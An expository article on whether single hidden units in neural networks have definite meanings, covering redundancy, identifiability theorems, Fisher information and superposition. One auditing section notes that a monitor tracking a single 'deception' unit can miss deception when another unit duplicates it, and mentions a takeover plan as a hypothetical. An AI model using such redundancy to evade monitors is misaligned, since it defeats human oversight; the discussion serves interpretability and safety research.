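# Redundant Hidden Units and the Meaning of Single Neurons in Neural Networks

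## Hidden units, what a reading of one claims, and how it can fail

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of data. The network has one or more layers of hidden units between its inputs and outputs, and each unit produces a single number. Researchers who want to know how a trained network arrives at its answers often describe these units one at a time. For example, they might say that one unit in an image classifier detects curves, or that one in a language model helps turn the name of a city into the name of its state. Such descriptions assume that there is a definite fact about what the unit does. This assumption may be wrong, because different sets of units can compute the same function, and because units can have duplicates or do several jobs at once.

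### What a hidden unit computes

The simplest case has a single hidden layer. McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, use the standard formula, which with the intercepts written out is

$$f(x,\theta)=\phi_o\Big[\gamma_0+\sum_{k=1}^{q}\gamma_k\,\phi_h\Big(\omega_{0k}+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\omega_{jk}x_j\Big)\Big].$$

Hidden unit *k* multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $\omega_{jk}$, adds up the products and an intercept $\omega_{0k}$ (or bias), and passes the sum through an activation function $\phi_h$. A common choice is the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output of $\phi_h$ is the unit's activation on that input. The network then multiplies each activation by an output weight $\gamma_k$, adds up the products and a final intercept $\gamma_0$, and applies an output function $\phi_o$,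 which usually leaves the sum unchanged for a continuous outcome. A deep network repeats the hidden step, using the activations of one layer as the inputs of the next.

The network's parameters, $\theta$, are its weights and biases. They are fixed after training, whereas activations change with every input. The input-output function is the whole map from $x$ to $f$. Someone who can query the network but not inspect its internals can observe only this function.

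McInerney and Burke fit such a network to the records of 1,338 people with American health insurance. It predicts medical charges from eight inputs using two hidden units, which gives it 21 parameters. Its typical error on held-out records was about \$4,600, compared with \$6,100 for a linear regression. The second hidden unit has a weight of 14.54 on smoking, 3.49 on body mass index and only 0.06 on age, so one might call it the unit for smoking and body mass.

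### Response readings and causal readings

That label is a reading of the unit, and it could mean two things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, separates descriptions of what makes a component active from descriptions of what happens once it is active. A response reading is a claim about what makes the unit active ("this unit detects curves"). A causal reading is a claim about what the unit contributes to the output ("this unit makes the model output 'Paris'"). In the formula above, the weights $\omega$ going into a unit determine its response, but its effect also depends on the output weight $\gamma_k$. If $\gamma_k$ is zero, the unit contributes nothing to the output, even if it detects curves perfectly.

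The curve example comes from *Curve Detectors* (2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues call a unit a curve detector only if curves themselves set it off, rather than something that tends to accompany them, if it still responds when their radius, colour or texture changes, and if it has no second, unrelated trigger. They call the first requirement "causality", but it concerns the unit's inputs and so still belongs to a response reading. Many of the photographs that most excited one of these units were of clocks, so a list of top images alone could have suggested a clock detector. The researchers therefore also tested artificial curves they had drawn, some of which raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above average. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched the activations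 well. But even in this study, which is about as careful as response readings get, clear and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total when cases were weighted by how strongly the unit fired. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images.

Causal readings need interventions. Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average, and patching replaces it with the value the unit had on another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes "the capital of France is". An experimenter records activations on the same sentence about Italy, copies one component's activation into the run about France, and checks whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, the component matters to the difference between the two answers. The test cannot detect what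 the two runs share, so a unit that ensured the answer was a city would show no effect.

Researchers can also intervene on groups of units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make the language model Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". About 200 units passed two tests almost perfectly. The model kept its preference for the right verb when every other unit in the same layers was held at its average, and lost that preference when only the chosen units were held at their averages. The second test also checks for substitutes, because the model would have kept its preference if other units could do the same work.

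### Parameters, surplus units and information

A fibre is the set of all parameter settings of one architecture that compute the same function. Some of these settings differ only by trivial symmetries. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights, for example, changes only their numbering. With the logistic curve, one can also reverse the sign of every weight into a unit, reverse its output weight, and correct the final intercept, because $\phi_h(-z)=1-\phi_h(z)$. Doing this to the insurance network's second unit would make it respond to non-smokers with a low body mass index and leave the predictions unchanged. Some other activation functions allow rescaling, where doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it cancel. For *q* logistic units, swaps and sign reversals give $2^q q!$ equivalent settings, which is 8 for two units and 46,080 for six. These symmetries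 do little harm to a reading, since anyone can translate it from one setting to another. Parameters are identifiable if the function determines them up to trivial symmetries.

A network is reducible if a network with fewer hidden units can compute exactly the same function; otherwise it is irreducible, or minimal. McInerney and Burke list three ways in which a network with one hidden layer can be reducible:

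- A unit has an output weight of zero.
- A unit receives the same weighted sum on every input, so that it merely acts as an intercept.
- Two units receive weighted sums that are always equal, or equal with opposite signs. These are twin units.

McInerney and Burke call a unit "redundant" only if it contributes nothing to the prediction. Interpretation requires a wider definition, under which a unit is redundant if other units already supply its contribution, or can supply it, exactly or approximately, on the inputs considered. Twins are redundant under this definition even when both contribute to the prediction.

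The Fisher information matrix gives a local measure of such surplus. If the network assigns probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ to an outcome $y$, the matrix is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)^{\top}\big].$$

For a small step $v$ in the space of parameters, $v^{\top}F\,v$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes, averaged over inputs. If this quantity is zero for some nonzero $v$, then $F$ is singular and $v$ is a flat direction, meaning that moving along it doesn't change the predictions to first order. Twin units produce a flat direction, because raising one twin's output weight and lowering the other's by the same amount doesn't change the predictions. For standard networks with one hidden layer, a theorem shows that $F$ is singular if and only if the network is reducible.

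Hidden units that are nearly surplus also cause trouble. McInerney and Burke simulated data from networks in which only three inputs mattered, then tried to estimate the uncertainty of the fitted weights. This requires inverting a version of the information matrix computed from the data. With two hidden units and 5,000 observations, the calculation gave a usable answer in every run. With six units, it did so in only 34% of runs unless they added a small penalty on large weights. The data in the six-unit runs came from networks with six units, so the extra units were probably very hard to tell apart rather than strictly surplus.

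### Three ways for a reading to fail

**Other parameters compute the same function.** Suppose twin units have output weights of 1 and 2. Only the sum, 3, affects the output, so weights of 10 and −7 would compute the same function. Removing the first twin lowers their joint weight from 3 to 2 in one network and from 3 to −7 in the other, so the causal reading of that unit differs between the networks even though their function is the same. A unit with an output weight of zero can have any incoming weights without changing the function, so the function doesn't constrain its response reading.

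A reading of a hidden unit can be true of a trained network, with its particular parameter settings, without showing that the task or the function requires such a unit, or that another network with the same behaviour contains one. Even with the parameters fixed, a network can have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations, and its experiments on very small networks found several incompatible accounts of the same network. It is also not settled what would make one of these accounts correct. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

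**Other units duplicate or replace this one.** This failure can occur even in a single network with fixed parameters. Suppose a later unit in a deep network becomes active if either of two earlier units is active. Ablating either earlier unit alone has no effect on inputs that activate both. An experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, though removing both would change the answer. The causal reading fails because a unit's contribution depends on what else is still in place, but the response readings may still be sound.

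**The unit responds to several unrelated things.** Such a unit is called polysemantic. A much-cited example from an image model fires at both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed shapes, in an essay that set off a dispute over how many units are readable. A unit can also look polysemantic only because a word has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) considers a language-model unit that appears to combine two concepts, "lender" and "riverside", because it is active for both senses of the word "bank".

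### Too many units, or too few

The best-known explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the convenient ideal in which each unit of an image classifier would fire for one visual feature, such as the colour red. With three concepts and two units that ideal is out of reach, but the network can still assign the concepts three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

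$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad d_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

When only the first concept is present, the activations are $d_1$, and measuring them along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Discarding the negative values correctly leaves only the first concept. When the first two concepts occur together, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so both are still detected, but at half strength. The scheme therefore works best when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Its drawback is that the first unit takes a non-zero value for all three concepts and the second for two of them.

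Redundancy and superposition can both spoil the reading of a single unit, but they have opposite causes. Twins, idle units and stand-ins occur when a network has more units than its function needs, and this surplus lets output weights shift from one twin to the other. In superposition, the network has too few units for the features it represents. Deleting or merging units can remove a surplus but would make a shortage worse. For superposition, researchers have instead turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sparse combination of learned directions that outnumber the units. A network could also be irreducible, with every weight fixed up to trivial symmetries, and still have only polysemantic units, so a unique set of parameters doesn't guarantee readable units.

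Polysemantic units do not by themselves prove superposition. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network might have room for every concept but store them along directions that do not line up with its units. There is some reason to expect alignment, because the activation function acts on each unit separately and so singles out the neuron basis, the axes given by the individual units. Arora and colleagues suggest this is probably why their circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the activations of hidden units than when they used the outputs of the same layers, where the activations are already mixed.

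### What an auditor needs from a reading

People who audit AI systems want to know more than the systems' answers reveal. Arora and colleagues hope that circuits will reveal reasoning steps that a model does not put into words, and Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the aims of their field. Suppose an auditor finds a unit that is active when a model deceives its user. If another unit can do the same job, a monitor that tracks only the first can miss the deception, and switching that unit off may have no effect. If the unit also responds to something else, such as fiction, the monitor will raise false alarms. And if the next version of the model computes much the same function with different units, the auditor has to start again.

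An audit also needs a complete account of what a unit does, which is harder to get than a good label. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that understanding part of what a unit does will not guarantee a full picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For example, a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks.

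Several kinds of evidence bear on how often readings fail in these ways. Mathematicians have proved when a network's function determines its parameters and when it does not, and measurements of curvature show how many nearly flat directions trained networks have. Experimenters have listed every candidate explanation of very small networks, trained the same architecture repeatedly to see whether the same units reappear, and removed or replaced units to see what takes over. For large language models, the evidence consists mostly of labels and tests of how well each label predicts when its unit will be active and what changing the unit will do.

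## Networks with one hidden layer: reducible units and singular Fisher information

The oldest proofs about when a function determines its network's parameters concern networks with one hidden layer, and for these the answer is close to complete. Most of the proofs use the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function. It is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the network is

$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\tanh(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

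Here $w_i$ contains the input weights of unit *i*, $b_i$ is its bias, $a_i$ is its output weight and $d$ is the final intercept. Reversing the signs of $w_i$, $b_i$ and $a_i$ together leaves the function unchanged. Logistic units have the same symmetry but need a correction to the intercept, which tanh units don't need because tanh is an odd function. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that the theorems also hold for the logistic curve, because it is a rescaled and shifted tanh.

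### Sussmann's theorem

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that a tanh network is reducible if and only if it contains an idle unit (with an output weight of zero), a constant unit (with only zero input weights) or a pair of twins. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the operations that remove a unit in each case: deleting the idle unit, folding the constant into the intercept, or merging the twins and adding their output weights (subtracting them, if the twins have opposite signs). It is harder to prove that no smaller tanh network computes the function if no unit is idle or constant and no two are twins.

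That is a special property of the activation function. Suppose the units squared their weighted sums instead. Then

$$(x+1)^2+(x-1)^2=2x^2+2,$$

so a single unit and an intercept could replace two units that are not twins. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, worked out which weights give the same function for a much wider class of activation functions. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, use their result to extend Sussmann's conditions. Roughly, the conditions carry over to any odd or even function for which every linear relation among shifted and rescaled copies breaks up into relations between pairs. Squaring fails this test. The logistic curve (once shifted to make it odd) and the Gaussian bell curve pass it.

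Sussmann also proved that if two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units, and permuting units and reversing signs turns one into the other. The parameters of an irreducible network are therefore identifiable up to these symmetries, and its fibre consists of $2^h h!$ isolated points.

The two networks need to agree only on a small open region of inputs, as Bioli and colleagues note, because two functions built from tanh that agree on such a region agree everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, prove that for networks with *P* parameters, agreement at almost every choice of 2*P* + 1 input points is also enough. For a network with 21 parameters, the size of the insurance model, that is 43 points. But the outputs at those points must be exact, and the result covers only networks of the same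 architecture. A network with two hidden layers might compute the same function with quite different units.

### Fukumizu's theorem

The statistician Kenji Fukumizu showed that the information matrix is singular if and only if the network meets one of Sussmann's three conditions. Equivalently, since $v^{\top}Fv$ can never be negative, the matrix is positive definite ($v^{\top}Fv>0$ for every nonzero $v$) exactly when the network is irreducible. Fukumizu was looking for a way to choose the most informative training examples, which required inverting the matrix, and in networks with surplus units the inverse did not exist. *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* states the theorem and sketches its proof, and Fukumizu published the full version in 1996.

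The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer, logistic units, a bias for every unit and a linear output. The observed outcomes equal the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs have a continuous probability density that is positive everywhere.

With Gaussian noise the matrix takes a simple form. The gradient of $\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ is $(y-f)\nabla_\theta f/\sigma^2$, and the average of $(y-f)^2$ is $\sigma^2$, which gives

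$$F=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\big],\qquad v^{\top}Fv=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(v\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x))^2\big].$$

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero. Since every region of inputs has positive probability, $v$ is a flat direction exactly when $v\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)=0$ for all $x$. So the Fisher information matrix is singular if and only if the partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to the parameters, as functions of $x$, are linearly dependent.

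One half of the theorem follows at once, because each kind of surplus unit produces a dependence. Grohs and Trödler name the flat direction in each case. The bias of an idle unit can change freely, a change in a constant unit's output weight can be absorbed by the intercept, and the output weights of twins can shift in compensating directions. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, write out the smallest example, a network $\gamma+\delta\,s(\alpha+\beta x)$ with one logistic unit $s$. Its gradient functions are

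$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha}=\delta s',\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial\beta}=\delta x s',\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial\gamma}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial\delta}=s.$$

If $\beta=0$, the unit is constant, so the last two functions are proportional and the matrix is singular.

For the other half, Fukumizu had to show that the gradient functions of an irreducible network are independent. His sketch uses complex numbers, and for a tanh network with one input the idea runs as follows. Suppose some combination of the gradient functions is zero for all real $x$:

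$$c_0+\sum_i\Big[c_i\tanh(u_i)+(\alpha_i+\beta_i x)\,a_i\tanh'(u_i)\Big]=0,\qquad u_i=w_ix+b_i.$$

The equation then also holds for complex $x$, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. The poles of unit *i* lie on the vertical line through $-b_i/w_i$, at heights $\pi(n+\tfrac12)/|w_i|$ for whole numbers *n*. Among the units that share a vertical line, the one with the largest $|w_i|$ has the lowest pole above the real axis. No other unit has this pole, so nothing else in the sum can cancel it. Near this pole $x_0$, tanh′ grows faster than tanh, so its coefficient $(\alpha_i+\beta_i x_0)\,a_i$ must be zero. Since $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are real and $x_0$ is not, both are zero. Then $c_i$ must also be zero, or the sum would still be infinite. The unit drops out, and repeating the step removes the others, leaving $c_0=0$. Fukumizu handles several inputs by varying them along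 well-chosen lines.

The argument uses all three parts of irreducibility, because a unit with $w_i=0$ has no poles, twin units have the same poles, and $a_i=0$ would allow any values of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$.

Sussmann's uniqueness result follows from the same independence. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh units that is zero everywhere. Any unit without a partner in the other network would need a coefficient of zero, which irreducibility rules out, so each unit has a partner with the same weights up to sign. Bioli and colleagues give an elementary proof along these lines.

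The assumption about inputs matters in practice. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has a single input that is always 0 or 1. The network has four parameters but makes only two predictions, so at least two directions in parameter space leave both predictions unchanged to first order. The matrix is therefore singular even if the network is irreducible. For the same reason, a matrix averaged over a finite data set is singular whenever a network with one output has more parameters than there are distinct inputs. A singular matrix computed from data therefore does not prove that the network has a surplus unit.

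The insurance network of McInerney and Burke has several yes-or-no inputs, including smoking, but age and body mass index vary almost continuously, which is enough to support the interpretations of its hidden units. The first unit gives age and body mass weights of 0.65 and 0.02, while the second depends mostly on body mass, so neither unit is constant and they are not duplicates. Among people with the same yes-or-no answers, the network's output as a function of age and body mass determines these weights and each unit's offset. Comparing the offsets between groups then determines the weight on smoking. If both output weights are nonzero, every network of this form with two logistic units that computes the same function has a unit for smoking and body mass, up to a reversal of sign.

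### Two units where one would do

The simplest reducible network shows what happens to readings when the conditions fail. Leave out the biases and take

$$f(x)=a_1\tanh(w_1x)+a_2\tanh(w_2x),\qquad w_1=w_2=1,\qquad a_1+a_2=2.$$

The function is $2\tanh x$ however these twins divide the output weight, but the effect of removing one depends on the division:

| Output weights $(a_1,a_2)$ | Both units | Unit 1 removed | Unit 2 removed |
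|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $2\tanh x$ | $\tanh x$ | $\tanh x$ |
| (2, 0) | $2\tanh x$ | 0 | $2\tanh x$ |
| (5, −3) | $2\tanh x$ | $-3\tanh x$ | $5\tanh x$ |

Unit 1 supplies half of the output in the first network and all of it in the second. In the third, unit 1 supplies more than the full output and unit 2 subtracts the excess.

At (1, 1) the gradient with respect to $(a_1,a_2,w_1,w_2)$ is

$$\nabla f=\big(\tanh x,\ \tanh x,\ x\,\mathrm{sech}^2x,\ x\,\mathrm{sech}^2x\big),$$

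where $\mathrm{sech}^2x=1-\tanh^2x$ is the slope of tanh. The information matrix is therefore

$$F=\frac1{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}A&A&B&B\\A&A&B&B\\B&B&C&C\\B&B&C&C\end{pmatrix},$$

with $A=\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2x]$, $B=\mathbb{E}[x\tanh x\,\mathrm{sech}^2x]$ and $C=\mathbb{E}[x^2\mathrm{sech}^4x]$. It has four columns but only two different ones, and these are not proportional, so its rank is 2. That leaves two flat directions.

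Along $(1,-1,0,0)$, output weight moves from unit 2 to unit 1. The function stays exactly the same, however far one goes. Along $(0,0,1,-1)$, the input weights move apart, and the function becomes

$$\tanh\big((1+\varepsilon)x\big)+\tanh\big((1-\varepsilon)x\big)\approx 2\tanh x-2\varepsilon^2x^2\tanh x\,\mathrm{sech}^2x.$$

The change in output has no term in $\varepsilon$, which is why it does not show up in the matrix, but it does have a term in $\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $x=1$, one unit's activation rises by 0.039 and the other's falls by 0.045, so the output drops from 1.523 to 1.517. The units are no longer twins, and the network is now irreducible.

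Counting flat directions therefore overstates how freely the parameters can move without changing the function, and the overstatement grows with the number of inputs. For a pair of twins with eight inputs and biases, the same calculation gives ten flat directions. Nine of them separate the twins' input weights or biases and so change the function at second order. Only the tenth, which trades output weight between the twins, preserves the function exactly.

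Now set $a_2=0$ and $a_1=2$. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla f=\big(\tanh x,\ \tanh(w_2x),\ 2x\,\mathrm{sech}^2x,\ 0\big).$$

The zero at the end means that $w_2$ can take any value. Unit 2 can respond as $\tanh x$, $\tanh 40x$ or $-\tanh x$, and $f$ is still $2\tanh x$. At most values of $w_2$ the matrix has rank 3, and changing $w_2$ is the only flat direction. At $w_2=1$ the rank falls to 2, because the two units also have the same input weight and output weight can be shifted between them. Two lines of equivalent settings cross at this point. Moving along either line leaves the function unchanged, but giving unit 2 both some output weight and a different input weight leaves both lines and changes the function. If $w_2=0$, unit 2 always outputs zero and its output weight is the free parameter.

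The crossing lets one unit take over from another. Suppose unit 1 produces the whole output and unit 2 has output weight zero. We can move $w_2$ to 1, shift the output weight from unit 1 to unit 2, and then change $w_1$ freely. Unit 2 now produces the whole output, and the function has been $2\tanh x$ throughout. Farrugia-Roberts proves that moves like these can connect any two parameter settings in the fibre of a reducible tanh network, along a path of straight segments that never leaves the fibre. If at least half of the units are surplus, seven segments are always enough. An irreducible network has no such paths, since its fibre is a set of isolated points.

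### What the function still fixes

The twins in the example have no definite share of the output, but each must compute $\tanh x$, up to sign, as long as both have nonzero output weights and vary with the input. An idle unit has no effect on the output, so its response is arbitrary. A reading of that response can be accurate and still describe something that training produced by chance.

Redundant units can be more misleading in a larger network. If we add two units to the example that both compute $\tanh 4x$, with output weights of 7 and −7, they cancel and $f$ is still $2\tanh x$. Ablating one of them changes the output by up to 7, which would make it look like the most important unit in the network. Yet computing $f$ doesn't require a unit that responds to $4x$, and the two units would cancel with any other input weight they shared. Ablating both together would reveal the redundancy, because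 the output wouldn't change.

The well-defined objects are groups of units. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a procedure for finding them. It first folds constant units into the intercept, then groups the remaining units by input weights and bias, up to sign, and adds up the output weights within each group. Finally, it discards every group whose total is zero. The order matters because both units in the cancelling pair appear to contribute until they are merged. The number of groups left, called the rank, is the smallest number of hidden units that can compute the function. The function determines each group's response and total output weight up to sign, so it is safe to interpret a whole group but not a single member.

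Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, reaches the same division through statistics. He considers two-unit networks fitted to data from a one-unit function and finds the example's two families of solutions, one with a free input weight and one with a fixed sum of output weights. He then reparameterizes a general network so that one block contains everything the data cannot determine. This block consists of the fraction that each twin contributes to its group and the input weights and biases of idle units.

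The number of groups can be estimated from data. The usual way to choose the number of hidden units is to reward fit and penalise size, as the Bayesian information criterion does. The standard justification for this criterion requires an invertible information matrix, which a network with surplus units lacks. But Rynkiewicz proves that such criteria still converge to the true number as the data grow, if the parameters stay within fixed bounds and no unit's input weights come too close to zero. An earlier result by Fukumizu suggests that the Bayesian criterion can fail when the parameters are unbounded.

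### Nearly reducible networks

Exactly reducible parameter settings are rare. *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2024) describes the settings up to any given rank as a union of linear subspaces. Those with a surplus unit form lower-dimensional subspaces, like lines or planes in a larger space, so a randomly chosen network has probability zero of landing on one. This does not show that ordinary networks are irreducible or that readings of their individual units are safe.

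First, the parameters that training produces are not random. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks of one to five hidden units on a problem with two inputs. When the units had no biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended with exact duplicate units. Duplicates were very rare when the units had biases, so they may be mostly a feature of very simple networks.

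Nearly identical units are the larger obstacle. Suppose the two units in the example have output weights of 1 and input weights of 1 and 1.02. By Sussmann's theorem this network is irreducible, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and the function determines both output weights. But changing the output weights from (1, 1) to (5, −3) alters the output by less than 0.04, on a function that ranges from −2 to 2. With noisy data, an analyst would need a great many observations to tell the two settings apart, even though ablating unit 1 gives opposite results in them. The causal reading is well defined in theory, but the function barely constrains it in practice. Training also tends to be slow near such parameter settings.

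Bioli and colleagues prove that this vagueness has a limit. If a sequence of networks with *n* hidden units converges, as functions, to an irreducible network with *n* units, their parameters stay bounded. Together with Sussmann's uniqueness result, this means that their units must eventually resemble the units of that network. The theorem gives no rate, and if two units are nearly identical, the functions may have to match very closely before it is useful in practice. The bound also fails if the limit is reducible. For example, two units with input weights of 1.0001 and 1 and output weights of 100 and −100 give a function that never exceeds 0.005. If the input weights move closer together, the output weights can grow without limit while the function shrinks to zero.

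Near-twins can also do something that no single unit can. Bioli and colleagues give the example

$$\frac{\tanh\big((1+h)x\big)-\tanh x}{h}\ \longrightarrow\ x\,\mathrm{sech}^2x\qquad\text{as } h\to0.$$

The limit rises, peaks and falls back towards zero, while a tanh unit only rises or only falls. Martinelli and colleagues found that gradient-based training often heads for such arrangements from ordinary random starting points, more often when the target function is rough. The input weights of two units converge while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. With activation function $\phi$, the pair approaches

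$$c\,\phi(w\cdot x)+(v\cdot x)\,\phi'(w\cdot x),$$

where the second term is a linear function of the inputs that $\phi'$ switches on and off. Networks that ended this way fitted the data about as well as others. A response reading would find two almost identical units, and ablating either would wreck the output, although what the pair computes depends on the small difference between them.

Farrugia-Roberts measures closeness to reducibility with the proximate rank, the lowest rank of any network whose parameters each differ from the original's by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$. A fast procedure gives an upper bound. It takes the units one at a time and adds each to an existing group if its input weights and bias lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of the group's first unit; otherwise the unit starts a new group. The procedure leaves out nearly constant units at the start, and at the end it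 drops any group whose total output weight is close to zero. The bound can exceed the proximate rank. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and input weights of 1.00 and 1.15, the procedure finds two groups, although moving both weights to 1.075 would merge the units.

Computing the proximate rank exactly is hard in the worst case. For a network with one input, each unit is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its input weight and bias, and merging units amounts to covering the points with as few squares of side $2\varepsilon$ as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows that one can arrange the points so that a small cover exists exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. Deciding whether the proximate rank is below a given number is therefore NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Networks in practice may be easier, since the proof relies on contrived ones and people routinely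 find good solutions to other NP-complete problems, such as grouping data points into clusters. A low bound from the fast procedure is good evidence of near-reducibility, but a high bound doesn't rule it out.

However, networks with similar parameters can compute noticeably different functions. For example, a network might have two hidden units with input weights of 1.02 and 1 and output weights of 50 and −50. Moving each input weight by 0.01, to 1.01, makes the units cancel, so the proximate rank at that radius is zero. But the original network is not close to constant, since its output peaks at about 0.44. Small changes in the parameters have large effects because the output weights are large. Fukumizu's test for surplus units avoids this problem by merging two units only if the average squared difference between their activations, multiplied by the square of an output weight, falls below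 a threshold that shrinks as the training set grows. Similar tests pick out nearly constant and nearly idle units. In one experiment, he started with three hidden units for a function that needs only one, and the tests removed surplus units during training, which kept the Fisher information matrix invertible.

Both methods look for units that are redundant on their own or that nearly duplicate other units. This is enough to find exact redundancy among tanh units, but it can miss approximate redundancy. For example, the average of $\tanh x$ and $\tanh 1.4x$ matches $\tanh 1.2x$ to within about 0.01 for every $x$, so two units can replace a third that nearly duplicates neither. Farrugia-Roberts acknowledges more generally that a network close to a reducible setting can be compressed with little loss, but many networks that compress well need not be close to one. They may compress only on the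 inputs that matter, or into a network with quite different weights.

It is an open question how often trained networks are nearly reducible in this sense. Farrugia-Roberts cites 2021 experiments in which Casper and colleagues found many units with weak or strongly correlated outputs in trained networks. They could delete or merge these units, using steps much like Sussmann's, without a large effect on performance.

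## Deep networks: proofs that singular, reducible and non-identifiable come apart

In a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, a singular Fisher information matrix, a surplus unit and undetermined parameters occur together. They don't always occur together in networks with many hidden layers and other activation functions, which include most networks in use today. Even when such a network has no surplus unit, its Fisher information matrix can be singular, and the function it computes can leave its units' parameters undetermined.

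### Why every ReLU unit adds a flat direction

The first of these failures comes from the activation function and can occur with only one hidden layer. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and otherwise passes the sum on unchanged, so $[z]_+=\max(0,z)$. Multiplying the sum by any $\lambda>0$ therefore multiplies the output by the same factor, $[\lambda z]_+=\lambda[z]_+$. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, explain that in a ReLU network of any depth, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ leaves the network's function unchanged.

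Suppose a unit contributes $a[wx+b]_+$ to the output. A small step along $v=(w,b,-a)$ raises the incoming parameters and lowers the output weight in proportion. Where the unit is active, the effect on the output is

$$w\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}+b\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}-a\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}=a(wx+b)-a(wx+b)=0,$$

and where it is inactive, all three derivatives are zero. So $v$ is a flat direction and the Fisher information matrix is singular. The network $f(x)=[x]_+$ shows that this has nothing to do with surplus. It has one hidden unit, and without that unit it could compute only a constant, yet its matrix is singular like that of every other ReLU network. Tanh units escape because their only symmetry of this kind is a reversal of sign, which jumps from one setting to another and leaves no direction to move along.

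Rescaling does not affect an interpretation of a unit based on what it responds to, but it can affect comparisons between units. If one unit reaches an activation of 10 and another only 1, rescaling can reverse their order, so ranking units by activation or by the size of their incoming weights is arbitrary. Multiplying each activation by the unit's outgoing weight removes the problem.

The Fisher information matrix is still useful if we discount the flat directions that come from scaling. The functional dimension of a network at a given parameter setting is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter its function. With Gaussian noise and inputs that cover the whole space, it equals the rank of the matrix. Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden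 units. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has 15 parameters and four hidden units, so its functional dimension is at most 11. If the rank is below this bound, the network has further flat directions. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses the term "hidden symmetries" for changes that preserve the function but are not permutations or rescalings.

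### Recovering units from the folds in a function

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along folds. Each unit in the first hidden layer produces a fold where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs, the fold is a straight line, and the slope of the output changes across it by the unit's output weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. In a network with one hidden layer, the folds and slopes almost always determine every unit up to permutation and scaling.

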